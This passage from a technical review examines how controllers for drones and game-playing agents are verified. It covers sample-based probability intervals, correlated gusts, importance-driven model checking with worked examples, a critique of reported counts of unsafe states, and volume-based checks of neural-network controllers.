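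The same correction would widen the drone's intervals only a little, because they depend on β only through its logarithm. Even under the more demanding Theorem 2, an overall confidence of 95 percent requires a β of about 7.7 × 10⁻¹¹. With that β, the lower bound for a region that contains all 3,200 samples falls from 0.996 to 0.990, and about 7,900 samples would restore it. The drone runs used up to 12,800 samples. A proper guarantee of 0.75 therefore looks achievable, but Badings and colleagues do not report one.

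A different gap affects both the drone and the satellite. If no sample lands in a region, the method sets the probability of going there to zero, although the formula would give an upper bound of 0.094 with 100 samples, or 0.004 with 3,200. If all 100 samples again land in one region, its interval runs from 0.906 to 1. But every other region has probability zero and the total must be 1, so the lower bound has no effect and the outcome is certain in the model.

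In the drone model, the samples are more spread out. With 3,200 samples, an action leads to about 19 different regions on average. Quadrupling the number of samples adds only about 1 percent more transitions, so most of the possible outcomes have already appeared. The missing outcomes are rare, but they include those caused by the largest gusts, which may be the ones that lead to a crash.

### Nonlinear motion and unseen outcomes

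The method also needs linear equations of motion with exactly known coefficients, including the drone's mass. With nonlinear equations, the set of states that can reach a target may have an awkward shape, which makes it hard to decide which actions to allow.

Recent work has removed much of this restriction. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) used samples to learn both the available actions and the probability intervals for nonlinear systems. Later that year, *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) dropped the need to know the equations. Its method requires only noisy observations of the system and an upper limit on the system's Lipschitz constant, which measures how far apart two nearby states can end up after the same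 action and the same gust.

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) turned this approach into a software tool. The tool simulates a flight from one point in a region and records where it ends. From any other point in the region, the same gust would have taken the drone to within a known distance of that end point, so the tool draws a box around it. A box wholly inside the next region counts towards the lower bound, and one that touches the region counts towards the upper bound. The resulting intervals account for both the uncertainty about the starting point and the limited number of samples.

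DARSY also closes both gaps in the drone's guarantee. It divides the permitted error by the total number of intervals before calculating them, so the overall confidence is the one the user asked for. To handle unseen outcomes, it uses one batch of samples to select a group of likely next regions and a second, independent batch to calculate the intervals, including an upper bound on the probability of landing outside the group. It treats any landing outside the group as a failure, which can make the guarantee too low but not too high.

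### Gusts that depend on earlier gusts

DARSY still assumes that the noise at each step is independent and comes from the same distribution. But in real wind, a strong gust usually lasts for a while, and an afternoon can be windier than the morning. The Dryden model, in its usual form, also generates gusts that change gradually. Badings and colleagues nonetheless treat the drone's noise as independent, and they do not say whether the gusts in their simulated flights were correlated. If the gusts were independent, the flights did not test the independence assumption.

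Correlation between gusts can make a flight more dangerous. Suppose one strong gust pushes the drone close to a wall, and a second strong gust straight afterwards pushes it into the wall. If each gust has a 10 percent chance of being strong, independently of the other, the risk of a crash is 1 percent. If a strong gust is followed by another 60 percent of the time, the risk is 6 percent. With a limit of 5 percent, the drone's starting state is safe in the first case and unsafe in the second, although strong gusts are equally common overall.

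Correlation between gusts over time can also make a flight safer. Suppose a single strong gust can cause a crash, and the chance of one is one in a thousand per step. Over 64 steps with independent gusts, the risk of a crash is 6.2 percent. If each gust lasts for four steps, the drone meets only 16 separate gusts and the risk falls to about 1.6 percent. Whether assuming independence understates or overstates the risk therefore depends on what makes the controller fail, and the best check is to fly it in simulated wind with realistic correlation.

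If the distribution changes with time in a known way, the modeller can collect a separate set of samples for each time step, as Badings and colleagues note, though this requires more data and more intervals. Correlation is harder to handle. One option is to add the current gust to the drone's state, so that the next gust depends only on the state. With three wind directions and five levels for each, the drone model would grow from 25,515 regions to about 3.2 million. The controller would also have to measure or estimate the wind.

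Chen and colleagues instead start from a nominal distribution, such as one based on flight data, and let an imaginary opponent replace it at every step with any distribution within a chosen distance θ. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For instance, making every gust 0.5 units stronger in the same direction gives a distribution at a distance of 0.5. The controller has to meet the required probability whatever the opponent chooses. In their experiments, controllers designed this way succeeded significantly more often, even with limited knowledge of the noise.

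Since the opponent may choose a new distribution at each step, the guarantee covers wind that changes during the flight. It should also cover correlated gusts, as long as the distribution of the next gust, given all the earlier ones, stays within distance θ. Strong correlation needs a large θ, which lowers the probability that any controller can guarantee. Chen and colleagues also assume that disturbances have a maximum size, so users of their method must still judge how large a gust can be.

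## Counting unsafe states by model checking

Once a model has its transition probabilities, software can calculate which states are unsafe under a given policy. It does this through *probabilistic model checking*, which computes the probability that a model satisfies a stated property, such as never hitting a building. The simplest approach is to query the policy in every state and record the action it returns. Deleting all other actions from the MDP leaves a Markov chain, a model in which only chance determines what happens next. The backward recursion for Pπ then gives the safety probability from every state.

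*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a 2026 paper on the model checker Storm, compares Pπ with Pmax in a board game where players pick fruit before a raven arrives. A strategy for winning the whole game picks all the cherries in time with a probability of 0.77 (Pπ), while the highest possible probability is 0.91 (Pmax). The strategy also has to pick other fruit, so the gap does not indicate a mistake.

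It takes less computation to query the policy only in the states it can reach from one starting state. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC does this. COOL-MC queries the policy at the starting state, adds every state that the chosen action can lead to, and repeats this for each added state until it finds no new ones. The result is exact for that starting state but does not cover flights that begin elsewhere.

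Pranger and colleagues presented *importance-driven testing* at NeurIPS 2024. The method covers every state in the model but usually queries the policy in only some of them.

### The algorithm

The algorithm needs an MDP, a safety objective and a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. For each state, it calculates two numbers. The *optimistic estimate* is the highest safety probability of any policy that agrees with all the answers so far, and the *pessimistic estimate* is the lowest. Each round has six steps:

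1. Calculate both estimates for every state, using the backward recursion with a maximum over actions for one and a minimum for the other.
2. Mark a state safe if its pessimistic estimate is at least δ, and unsafe if its optimistic estimate is below δ.
3. Stop if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance ε in every state, or if the budget for queries has run out.
4. Rank the states by how much the choice of action changes the optimistic estimate.
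5. Query the policy in the m highest-ranked states.
6. Delete the actions that the policy did not choose in those states, and return to step 1.

The ranking in step 4 uses the formula

rank(s) = maxₐ e_opt(s, a) − minₐ e_opt(s, a)

where e_opt(s, a) is the best safety probability still possible after taking action a in state s. In open sky, every action may leave the drone equally safe, so the rank is zero. Close to a wall, one push may be fine and another fatal, so the rank is high.

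Before the first query, the optimistic estimate is Pmax. The first round therefore finds all the unavoidable unsafe states without querying the policy, and any state the algorithm later marks unsafe is avoidable.

The proof that the verdicts are correct is short. The algorithm deletes only actions that the policy would not take, so the policy is always among those that the reduced model allows. Its true safety probability must then lie between the two estimates:

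e_pes(s) ≤ Pπ(s) ≤ e_opt(s)

If the worst policy that fits the answers meets the threshold from s, so does the policy under test, whatever it would do in the unqueried states. Each deletion leaves fewer policies to consider, so the pessimistic estimate cannot fall and the optimistic one cannot rise. Once the algorithm has queried every state, each state has a single action left, so only one policy remains and both estimates equal Pπ.

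In step 2, Pranger and colleagues' pseudocode marks a state unsafe if the optimistic estimate is below δ, but their text also includes states where the estimate equals δ. The pseudocode must be right, because two of their experiments set δ to 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the rule in the text would make every state in those experiments unsafe.

### A worked example

Suppose a drone can be near a wall, in a gap between buildings, in open air or in a tight corner, and every flight ends in a landing or a crash. The drone has two possible actions in each state.

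| State | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | Brake: lands 0.98, crashes 0.02 | Coast: lands 0.60, crashes 0.40 |
| Gap | Slow: lands 0.90, drifts to the wall 0.10 | Fast: lands 0.50, drifts to the wall 0.50 |
| Open air | Short cut: enters the gap | Detour: lands 0.98, crashes 0.02 |
| Corner | Climb: lands 0.90, crashes 0.10 | Turn: lands 0.87, crashes 0.13 |

The threshold is 0.95, the tolerance is 0.05 and the algorithm makes one query per round. In the gap, the best case is to fly slowly and brake at the wall if necessary, which gives 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.998. The worst case is to fly fast and coast at the wall, which gives 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.80. The next table shows both estimates for each state, and how they change for a policy that coasts at the wall and flies fast through the gap.

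| State | Before any query | Rank | After querying the wall | Rank | After querying the gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Gap | 0.80 to 0.998 | 0.008 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Open air | 0.80 to 0.998 | 0.018 | 0.80 to 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.80 to 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Corner | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.03 |

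The corner is unsafe from the start, because even its best action falls short of 0.95. The algorithm queries the wall first because it has the highest rank. The policy coasts there, so the algorithm marks the wall unsafe. This raises the rank of the gap from 0.008 to 0.16, since flying fast matters much more if the drone doesn't brake at the wall. The second query shows that the policy flies fast, so the gap is unsafe too, and open air now has the highest rank. If the third query shows that the policy takes the detour, open air is safe with a probability of 0.98. The algorithm then stops with one safe state, one unavoidable unsafe state and two avoidable ones.

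Pranger and colleagues describe the same spread on a larger scale. A bad decision raises the rank of the states that lead to it, so the unsafe region grows from a hazard until it includes every state where the policy is unsafe.

A good policy takes fewer queries to check. If the first query had shown that the policy brakes at the wall, the pessimistic estimate would have risen to 0.98 at the wall, 0.99 in the gap and 0.98 in open air. That one query would have proved all three states safe.

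### The slippery grid

Pranger and colleagues first tried the algorithm on the slippery grid described earlier. The grid has 7 by 7 squares, and the agent can face four directions on each, which gives the 196 states. When the agent tries to move forward from a slippery square, it reaches the intended square with probability 3/9. It slips to the square directly on its left or right with probability 1/9 each, or diagonally forward to the left or right with probability 2/9 each.

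Pranger and colleagues trained both policies by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate the future reward of each action. One policy trained from a single start, and the other from starts drawn uniformly from the whole grid. Each trained for 500,000 steps, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. The safety objective was to avoid the lava with probability 1 and no time limit.

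For the policy trained from a single start, the algorithm sorted the states into 145 safe and 51 unsafe ones in five rounds and 33 queries, and left none undecided. A version that used the same estimates but queried states in random order had to query nearly the whole grid. For the policy trained from varied starts, which has no avoidable unsafe states, one round of at most ten queries was enough.

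These verdicts are exact for the modelled grid, but they are weaker evidence about training because the comparison covers only one policy of each kind. Another training run might have produced different results.

Because the threshold is 1, a state counts as unsafe if the agent has any chance of reaching the lava from it. The count of 51 therefore doesn't depend on how likely each slip is. If the agent moved as intended 99 percent of the time but every slip remained possible, the same policy would still have 51 unsafe states.

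The algorithm took 12.3 seconds, compared with 25.6 for random order, but querying the policy took only 0.11 and 0.41 seconds of that time, respectively. Querying all 196 states at once and then running a single calculation would probably have been faster than either. Saving queries matters more when each one is slow or expensive. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses a language model as the policy and queries it in every state the policy can reach.

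Pranger and colleagues skipped states whose rank was close to zero. If every remaining rank is exactly zero, skipping these states loses no information, because every action preserves the best safety probability still available and the two estimates already agree. But small ranks can add up, so a policy that lowers the safety probability by 0.001 at each of 100 steps lowers it by up to 0.1 in total. Skipping such states cannot cause any state to be misclassified, because the bounds still hold, but it can leave some states unclassified.

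### States that stay undecided

The stopping rule in step 3 can also leave states undecided, because the algorithm stops once the two estimates are close to each other, even if the threshold lies between them. Suppose a state has a pessimistic estimate of 0.93 and an optimistic one of 0.97. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95, the algorithm stops without proving the state safe or unsafe.

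A threshold of 1 makes states more likely to remain undecided. For example, a state remains undecided if the lower and upper estimates of its safety probability are 0.96 and 1, although the policy's risk there is at most 4 percent.

The remedy is to keep querying until every state is marked safe or unsafe. This always works in a finite model with known probabilities, because the estimates eventually meet. If the tester stops earlier, the true number of unsafe states is at least the number marked unsafe and at most that number plus the number still undecided, so a published count should include both bounds.

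### Skiing, and what clustering gives up

Pranger and colleagues also tested a ready-made policy for Skiing, an Atari game in which a skier must avoid trees and poles. A state consists of the skier's position, one of eight tilts of the skis and a speed from 0 to 5, which makes about 2.2 million states. The objective was to avoid collisions for 200 steps with probability 1.

Querying every important state in a model of this size takes a long time, so this version of the algorithm groups similar states into clusters. In each round, it takes the states with a rank above 0.8 and clusters them by position, tilt, speed and rank. It then picks 20 percent of each cluster at random and runs the policy from those states. The whole cluster counts as unsafe if any run ends in a collision, and as safe otherwise. The algorithm then treats each cluster as a safe or failed end point and works backwards from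 there.

The skier avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle. Clusters averaging 25 states reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. Larger clusters saved less, because each collision led the algorithm to mark more states as unsafe, and it then had to run more tests around the enlarged unsafe region. Computing time fell only from 127 minutes to about 86, since the algorithm still had to calculate estimates for the whole model.

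Clustering loses the guarantee because the verdict on an untested state is a guess. Suppose 3 of the 25 states in a cluster are unsafe and the algorithm tests 5. The probability that it misses all three is

C(22, 5) / C(25, 5) ≈ 0.50

and a single unsafe state escapes 80 percent of the time. In a noisy environment, even a tested state can pass by luck.

A wrong verdict also affects other states. If the algorithm treats an unsafe cluster as a safe end point, it will overestimate the safety of states that lead there. Clustering can also cause safe states to be counted as unsafe, as when 24 of them share a cluster with one that fails. The count of unsafe states may therefore be too high or too low.

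### Policies that choose at random, and noisy sensors

Many learned policies are *stochastic*, meaning they choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. One query reveals only one of the possible actions, so deleting the rest would remove some that the policy might take next time. Pranger and colleagues left such policies to future work.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, solve the underlying problem by averaging. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, then

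Tπ(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a)

where the sum covers all the actions. In their example, a policy moves up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Moving up leads to position C with probability 0.8, and moving down leads there with probability 0.4. The overall probability of reaching C is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

They found that modelling only the most likely action can hide risk. In a version of Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall while dodging falling objects, this method gave a collision probability of 0, while the correct figure for the stochastic policy was 1. This is probably because the calculation had no time limit, so even a small chance of a wrong move at each step would eventually lead to a collision. In two other games, this method and the full calculation gave matching probabilities of a collision or of reaching the goal. The full calculation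 for Crazy Climber needed 40,960 states instead of 8,192 and took 1,313 seconds instead of 146.

Importance-driven testing could use the same averaging. After querying a state, the algorithm could replace all the actions there with a single averaged one. The bounds would still hold because, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* points out, deterministic policies already attain both the highest and the lowest probability.

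This method requires access to the action probabilities, which the software running the language models in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* did not provide. The study fixed the random seeds, which made the models deterministic. Its verdicts therefore apply to the models with those seeds and may not hold with others.

Observation noise causes the same difficulty for a deterministic controller. A drone that misreads its position may push left on one flight and right on another from the same physical state. *COOL-MC* (2026) models a policy that acts on observations, but a given state always produces the same observation. With random sensor errors, the tester would have to work out how often the errors lead to each action, then average as Gross and Spieker do. This gives the right answer only if the errors at different steps are independent.

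These methods also assume that the policy has no memory. If its action depends on the time step, the time step must be added to the state, which makes a model with 64 steps up to 64 times as large.

### Models with uncertain probabilities

Model checking results are guaranteed only for the modelled environment. If the real wind is stronger than the modelled wind, a state proved safe may be unsafe in flight, and querying the policy more often cannot reveal this.

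Intervals can represent some of this uncertainty. In an interval MDP, the pessimistic estimate would assume the worst transition probabilities as well as the worst actions, and the optimistic estimate would assume the best of both. The two estimates might then never converge. In the earlier example with 100 noise samples for one action, the worst probabilities gave a 0.84 chance of staying safe, and the best probabilities within the same intervals give about 0.998. The threshold of 0.95 lies between these estimates, so even a tester who knows that the policy takes this action would need more noise samples to tell whether the true chance meets the threshold.

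Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, show that verification reduces to analyzing an ordinary MDP when the model is "stable", meaning that every transition is either impossible or has a lower probability bound above zero. In a stable model, it is certain which transitions can occur. If an interval runs from zero to some positive number, the transition may not exist, so it is unclear which states the system can reach. Transitions caused by rare gusts often have such intervals because the gusts may be absent from the samples.

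*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probability intervals learned from samples to build a *shield*, a component that blocks a policy's unsafe actions while it runs. The paper proves that the shield works for the real system as long as the intervals contain the true probabilities. A shield decides which actions to block with the same kind of calculation used to count a policy's unsafe states, though it does not count them itself. Könighofer, one of the inventors of importance-driven testing, has published mostly on shields in recent years, judging by the selected papers on her university page, *Bettina Könighofer*.

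### Larger state spaces

Importance-driven testing reduces the number of queries, but it must still store every state and recalculate the estimates in every round. Marzari and colleagues describe heavy computation as a general weakness of methods that follow a policy over many steps.

Schmalz and Jain handle much larger problems by ignoring probabilities and deciding the safety of one state at a time. Their algorithm, iPI, starts with a candidate policy and follows every outcome of its actions. If every action in a state can lead to a known unsafe state, iPI marks that state unsafe too and tries a different action in the states before it. It stops when it finds a candidate that never fails or marks the starting state unsafe.

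The algorithm decided almost all the test cases within a second, including some with up to 80 integer variables, each with a maximum of 70. Models of that size have far too many states to list. The search is fast because it often finds a small loop of safe states where the system can stay forever, or finds, close to the starting state, a reason why the system cannot stay safe from there. In contrast, a method that worked backwards from all the failure states ran out of memory.

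iPI checks only whether a failure is possible at all, so it would suit the slippery grid with its threshold of 1, but not a drone in gusty wind. It also explores only the part of the model it needs to check one state, so counting the unsafe states in the whole model would require checking every state.

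## The drone benchmark: what the counts of 15 and 775 mean

Pranger and colleagues used importance-driven testing to check five drone controllers. DynAbs, the program Badings and colleagues published with their method, computed each controller for a different value of the noise setting η, from 0.1 for the lightest wind to 1.0 for the strongest. Pranger and colleagues tested each controller at the noise level it was computed for. The objective was to avoid violations with a probability of at least 0.95, with no time limit.

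| Noise setting η | Avoidable unsafe states | Share of all 25,517 states | Minutes, most important states first | Minutes, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 43 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 0.06% | 23 | 47 |
| 1.0 | 775 | 3.0% | 40 | 67 |

The algorithm left no state undecided at any of the five wind settings. Ranking the states by importance made the test almost seven times as fast at the lowest setting but less than twice as fast at the highest, probably because the choice of action matters in more states when gusts are large.

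The counts of 15 and 775 exclude states that no policy in the model could make safe. Pranger and colleagues label these unavoidable states "Unsafe States" and the avoidable ones "Policy Errors". They show the unavoidable states only as bars without printed values, on a chart whose axis runs to 8,000. If no bar goes past the top of the axis, some policy could make at least about 17,500 of the states safe, and the 775 make up at most about 4.4 percent of those. Readers can recompute the exact unavoidable counts from the team's published code and data.

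The unavoidable counts probably include the regions inside the buildings, which are forbidden states with a safety probability of zero. These regions would add the same number to every bar, whatever the wind.

Each state combines a position with a velocity, so the 775 states may cover fewer than 775 positions. The number of regions, the starting point and the edges of the goal are all consistent with a grid of 15 × 9 × 7 positions and three velocity bands on each axis, which gives 945 positions with 27 velocities each. If that is the grid, the 15 states could all share one position, and the 775 could cover as few as 29.

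### Why random testing reported more failures

Pranger and colleagues also ran a simpler test on the two controllers that had avoidable unsafe states. They started the drone in random states, let it fly for up to three time steps and recorded any violation. With a budget of 50,000 queries, an average of 613 runs failed at a noise setting of 0.75 and 1,120 at 1.0.

These figures are higher than 15 and 775 because random testing counts failed runs, so one bad state can add several failures. It also includes runs from states where no policy could have met the objective.

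As a rough estimate, the budget covers about 16,700 runs if nearly every run lasts three steps and each step takes one query. With 15 avoidable unsafe states among 25,517, only about 10 runs would start in one. Even if all 10 crashed, about 600 of the 613 failures would have started elsewhere. At the highest setting, about 506 runs would start in one of the 775 states, so at least 600 or so of the 1,120 failures would have started elsewhere.

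Most of the other failures probably began in unavoidable unsafe states, but some may have begun in safe ones, since a safe state can still carry a risk of up to 5 percent. If every state carried that much risk and every crash came within three steps, about 830 of 16,700 runs would fail even though the controller had no unsafe states.

Random testing can also miss unsafe states. For example, a three-step run ends before a drone can collide at a narrow gap four steps away. Between the two settings, the number of failed runs rose by a factor of 1.8, while the number of avoidable unsafe states rose by a factor of about 52, which random tests alone would not reveal.

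### What the counts leave open

The five results come from five controllers, each tested in the wind it was designed for, so they don't show how a single controller performs as the wind gets stronger. Testing every controller at every wind setting would take 25 combinations, and the experiment covers only the five in which the design and test settings match. An operator whose drone meets unexpectedly strong wind would need results from the other 20.

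The results cover only five settings and one map, so they are also weak evidence of where avoidable unsafe states start to appear. In this series they start somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75, but another arrangement of buildings could move that point.

Pranger and colleagues give no error bars for the counts because their verification involves no chance. This is correct for a given controller, but DynAbs computes its controllers from random samples of the noise. New samples could produce a different controller with a different count, so 15 could be unusually high or low for that setting.

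The zeros at the three lower settings have a related weakness. If the model used for testing came from the same samples as the controller, the test cannot detect a controller that looks safe only because those samples happened to contain few bad gusts. Badings and colleagues encountered this problem with their point-estimate models. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the Norwegian certification company DNV, similarly distinguishes a candidate safe set from evidence that failures are unlikely enough under realistic conditions.

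The noise settings are also hard to translate into real wind, because Pranger and colleagues say only that η controls the wind. Gusts at the highest setting are ten times as large as at the lowest if η multiplies their size, but only about 3.2 times as large if it multiplies their covariance.

The original wind samples add another uncertainty. Badings generated 100,000 gusts in *createTurbulenceSamples.py* with the Dryden model at "moderate" intensity, then divided them by 5. The script contains no explanation for the division, which may just convert units. Each sample is the last value of a simulated series, with a stated length of 1,000 steps, so the samples don't show how one gust follows another. If the five controllers used these samples, the counts apply to a wind in which a strong gust is no more likely after a strong gust than after a weak one.

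### What "avoidable" and "unavoidable" mean in this model

The finite model leaves out some of the drone's possible actions, so a state can count as unavoidable even though a better controller could have made it safe. For example, a drone near a wall might escape by aiming for a point between two of the model's targets.

The counts of 15 and 775 are more likely to be too low than too high for the drone described by the equations of motion, because every action in the model is also available to that drone, with the same probabilities of landing in each region. If some policy in the model reaches 0.95 from a state, the drone can do so too, provided that the transition probabilities are right and no collision goes unnoticed between the paired time steps.

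The model covers a limited range of velocities as well as positions, and exceeding either range presumably counts as leaving the permitted area. A gust that pushed the drone above the highest modelled speed would then count as a violation, even in open air. Badings and colleagues mention that a backup controller could bring such a drone back, but the model does not account for this.

The counts also do not measure how far the controller's safety probability in each state falls below the best possible one. The algorithm calculates bounds on these probabilities, so the team could have published the differences along with the counts.

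Nor do the counts show how often a flight would enter an unsafe state. Knowing the total risk from the usual starting point would help. Let r be the probability that a flight from there ever violates the safety condition. Any flight that enters an unsafe state has more than a 5 percent chance of a later violation, so

P(flight enters an unsafe state) < r / 0.05.

If r is 0.005, fewer than 10 percent of flights enter an unsafe state. This limit covers avoidable and unavoidable unsafe states together, and it holds whether there are 15 of them or several thousand.

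### Why an optimal controller can have avoidable unsafe states

A controller that maximised the probability of avoiding violations in the tested model would have no avoidable unsafe states, because it would achieve Pmax everywhere. The counts of 15 and 775 must therefore come from a difference between what DynAbs optimised and what the test measured. Pranger and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

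The most likely explanation is a difference in objective. The method of Badings and colleagues maximises the probability of reaching the goal in time without a collision, whereas the test checks only whether the drone avoids violations. A controller trained with their method may take a route with a higher risk of collision because the safer route often takes too long.

Suppose a drone has three options:

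- It can fly through a gap, where the risk of a collision is 0.2 times the noise setting. If it doesn't collide, it reaches the goal in time.
- It can take a detour, which reaches the goal in time with probability 0.90 and ends in a collision with probability 0.01. Otherwise, the drone runs out of time.
- It can hover in a sheltered place, where it is perfectly safe but never reaches the goal.

The table shows which route a controller takes if it maximises the chance of reaching the goal.

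| Noise setting | Success through the gap | Success by the detour | Best route | Probability of avoiding a collision on that route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Gap | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Gap | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.90 | Gap | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either | 0.90 or 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Detour | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Detour | 0.99 |

At a noise setting of 0.4, the controller makes the best choice for its objective but still fails the 0.95 test. The starting state is an avoidable unsafe state because both the detour and hovering would have passed. The detour would lower the chance of reaching the goal only from 0.92 to 0.90, while cutting the risk of a collision from 0.08 to 0.01.

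Above 0.5, the detour is the better route and the state is safe again. The number of avoidable unsafe states can therefore fall as the wind gets stronger, even if no state becomes unavoidably unsafe. A test at the benchmark's five settings could also miss the problem, because this state might fail at only one of them, 0.5, where the two routes tie. Similarly, the real benchmark's counts of zero at 0.25 and 0.5 do not rule out avoidable unsafe states at 0.4.

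If the detour in the example succeeded with a probability of only 0.70, the gap would be the better route at all five settings. The state would then be safe at 0.1 and 0.25 and unsafe from 0.5 upwards, which is closer to the real pattern. A map with many routes could combine this pattern with the example's original one.

The example also shows what testing the other 20 combinations might find. The controller computed for a wind setting of 0.1 flies through the gap. If it also does so at a setting of 1.0, it avoids a collision with probability 0.80, compared with 0.99 for the controller computed for 1.0.

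This explanation is a hypothesis. It fits the change of route that Badings and colleagues saw in heavy turbulence. That change shows that the map has routes with this kind of trade-off, but not that those routes caused the 775 unsafe states.

### Other possible causes

The time limit is another possible explanation. With a limit of 64 steps, the best action can depend on how many steps remain, but Pranger and colleagues tested policies whose action depends only on the state. Their model had 25,517 states. Adding the time step would have raised that to about 816,000, even with the steps grouped in pairs. Either DynAbs computed the controllers without a time limit, which it can also do, or the test used the actions for a single time step throughout the flight.

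Reusing the actions chosen for a single time step throughout a flight could by itself create unsafe states. Near the end of a flight, a drone far from the goal can no longer reach it in time. Hovering and hitting a wall then both score zero, so the calculation does not favour hovering. An action chosen at that point might be dangerous if the drone kept repeating it from the start of a flight.

The explanation based on the objective is weaker if there was no time limit. The detour in the example would no longer fail by taking too long, and a drone that kept flying would usually reach the goal or crash eventually. The two objectives could still favour different actions if the model contained places where the drone could hover forever without risk. The model can contain such places even if real wind has none, because the method of Badings and colleagues assigns zero probability to any outcome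 missing from the samples.

The probabilities may also have differed. DynAbs normally chooses actions by their worst case within probability intervals, while importance-driven testing requires a single value for each probability. Pranger and colleagues do not describe how they obtained these single values.

An invented example shows why this could matter. Two actions have 100 noise samples each, and β is 0.01. With action A, eight samples land in each of twelve safe regions, and one lands in each of four regions inside a building. With action B, 94 samples land in one safe region and six land in one region inside a building. Going by the plain fraction of samples that land in safe regions, A avoids a collision with probability 0.96 and B with probability 0.94.

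The intervals reverse the ranking of A and B. Each of A's four building regions has an upper bound of about 0.118, so its worst-case collision risk is about 0.47. B has one building region, with an upper bound of about 0.205, so a method that guards against the worst case chooses B. If the test then used the plain fractions, B would miss the 0.95 threshold and A would meet it, so the state would count as an avoidable unsafe state. Stronger wind spreads the outcomes over more regions, so this effect could also grow with the noise.

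To separate the objective from the other causes, someone could take the exact model used in the test at the highest setting and compute a new controller that maximises the chance of reaching the goal, with no time limit. If this controller also had about 775 avoidable unsafe states, the difference in objectives would be enough to explain the count. If it had almost none, the time limit or the probabilities would be the more likely cause.

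What a designer should do about the 775 states depends on their cause. If they come from the objective, they are part of a trade-off for reaching the goal more often, and the designer has to decide whether it is worthwhile. If they come from a mismatch in the time limit or the probabilities, they may reflect the test setup more than the controller.

### What to report with a count of unsafe states

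A reader can interpret a count of unsafe states only if the publication also gives:

- the safety condition, the required probability, the time limit, the length of a step and what happens when the drone reaches its goal
- the objective used to compute or train the controller, if it differs from the one in the test
- the noise distribution in physical units, and whether the controller and the test used the same samples
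- the size and limits of the model, the actions it leaves out and the way it turns intervals into single probabilities
- the avoidable, unavoidable and undecided counts, with forbidden states listed separately
- the difference between the controller's safety probability and the best possible one in each avoidable unsafe state
- the location of the unsafe states and how often flights from normal starting points enter them
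- results for several controllers computed from fresh samples, including tests in stronger wind than they were designed for.

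## Neural network controllers with continuous states

Importance-driven testing needs a finite list of states. The drone benchmark has one because its controller aims for the same target from everywhere in a region. A neural network controller can apply a slightly different force at every position and velocity, so it has no such list, and dividing the space into regions becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With ten intervals per variable, a drone with six state variables has a million regions, and one with twelve has a trillion.

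Instead of counting unsafe states, researchers may prove that a whole set of starting states is safe, put an upper limit on the risk from each state, or measure how much of the space they can prove safe or unsafe. All of these methods leave some states undecided, and an undecided state may be safe.

### One decision or a whole flight

Marzari and colleagues, in their July 2026 survey, distinguish checks of a single decision from checks of a whole trajectory. A single-decision check asks whether the network chooses a forbidden action for any input in a given set. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead and must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within the noise limit. The check requires only the network, not a model of how the robot moves. Even so, computing an exact answer is NP-hard, and in the worst case computing time grows exponentially with the network's size.

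A trajectory check, which also needs a model of the motion, tests whether any flight from a set of starting states can enter a forbidden state. The two checks can disagree. For example, a drone flying at a wall too fast to stop may brake as hard as it can at every step and still crash, even though each decision is right. Conversely, one forbidden push towards a wall may do no harm if the controller corrects it at the next step. In the sense used for the drone benchmark, whether a state is unsafe depends on the whole trajectory.

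### Measuring the volume of unsafe inputs

The closest equivalent of a count is a volume. Marzari and colleagues define the set of unsafe inputs as

Γ = {x in X such that f(x) is in Y}

where X is the set of inputs to check, f is the network and Y is the set of unsafe outputs. To measure Γ, software divides X into cells and calculates bounds on the network's output over each cell. A cell is proved safe if the bounds contain no unsafe output and proved unsafe if they contain nothing else. If the bounds contain both kinds, the software splits the cell and repeats the calculation until it reaches a limit. The cells left over are undecided.

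Suppose a network has two inputs whose possible values form a square, and the points above the diagonal are unsafe. On a 4 × 4 grid, six cells are safe, six are unsafe, and the four on the diagonal, or 25 percent, are undecided. On a 16 × 16 grid, the undecided share falls to 6 percent. If the output bounds are slightly too wide, so that the cells next to the diagonal are also undecided, the share on the 16 × 16 grid is 18 percent. The undecided share differs across these cases even though the network and the number of inputs for which it makes a bad decision stay the same.

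Splitting only the undecided cells takes 253 checks to reach the resolution of a 64 × 64 grid, compared with 4,096 for checking every cell. But with six inputs, a similar boundary at that resolution passes through about a billion cells. Measuring the volume exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any yes-or-no problem in NP.

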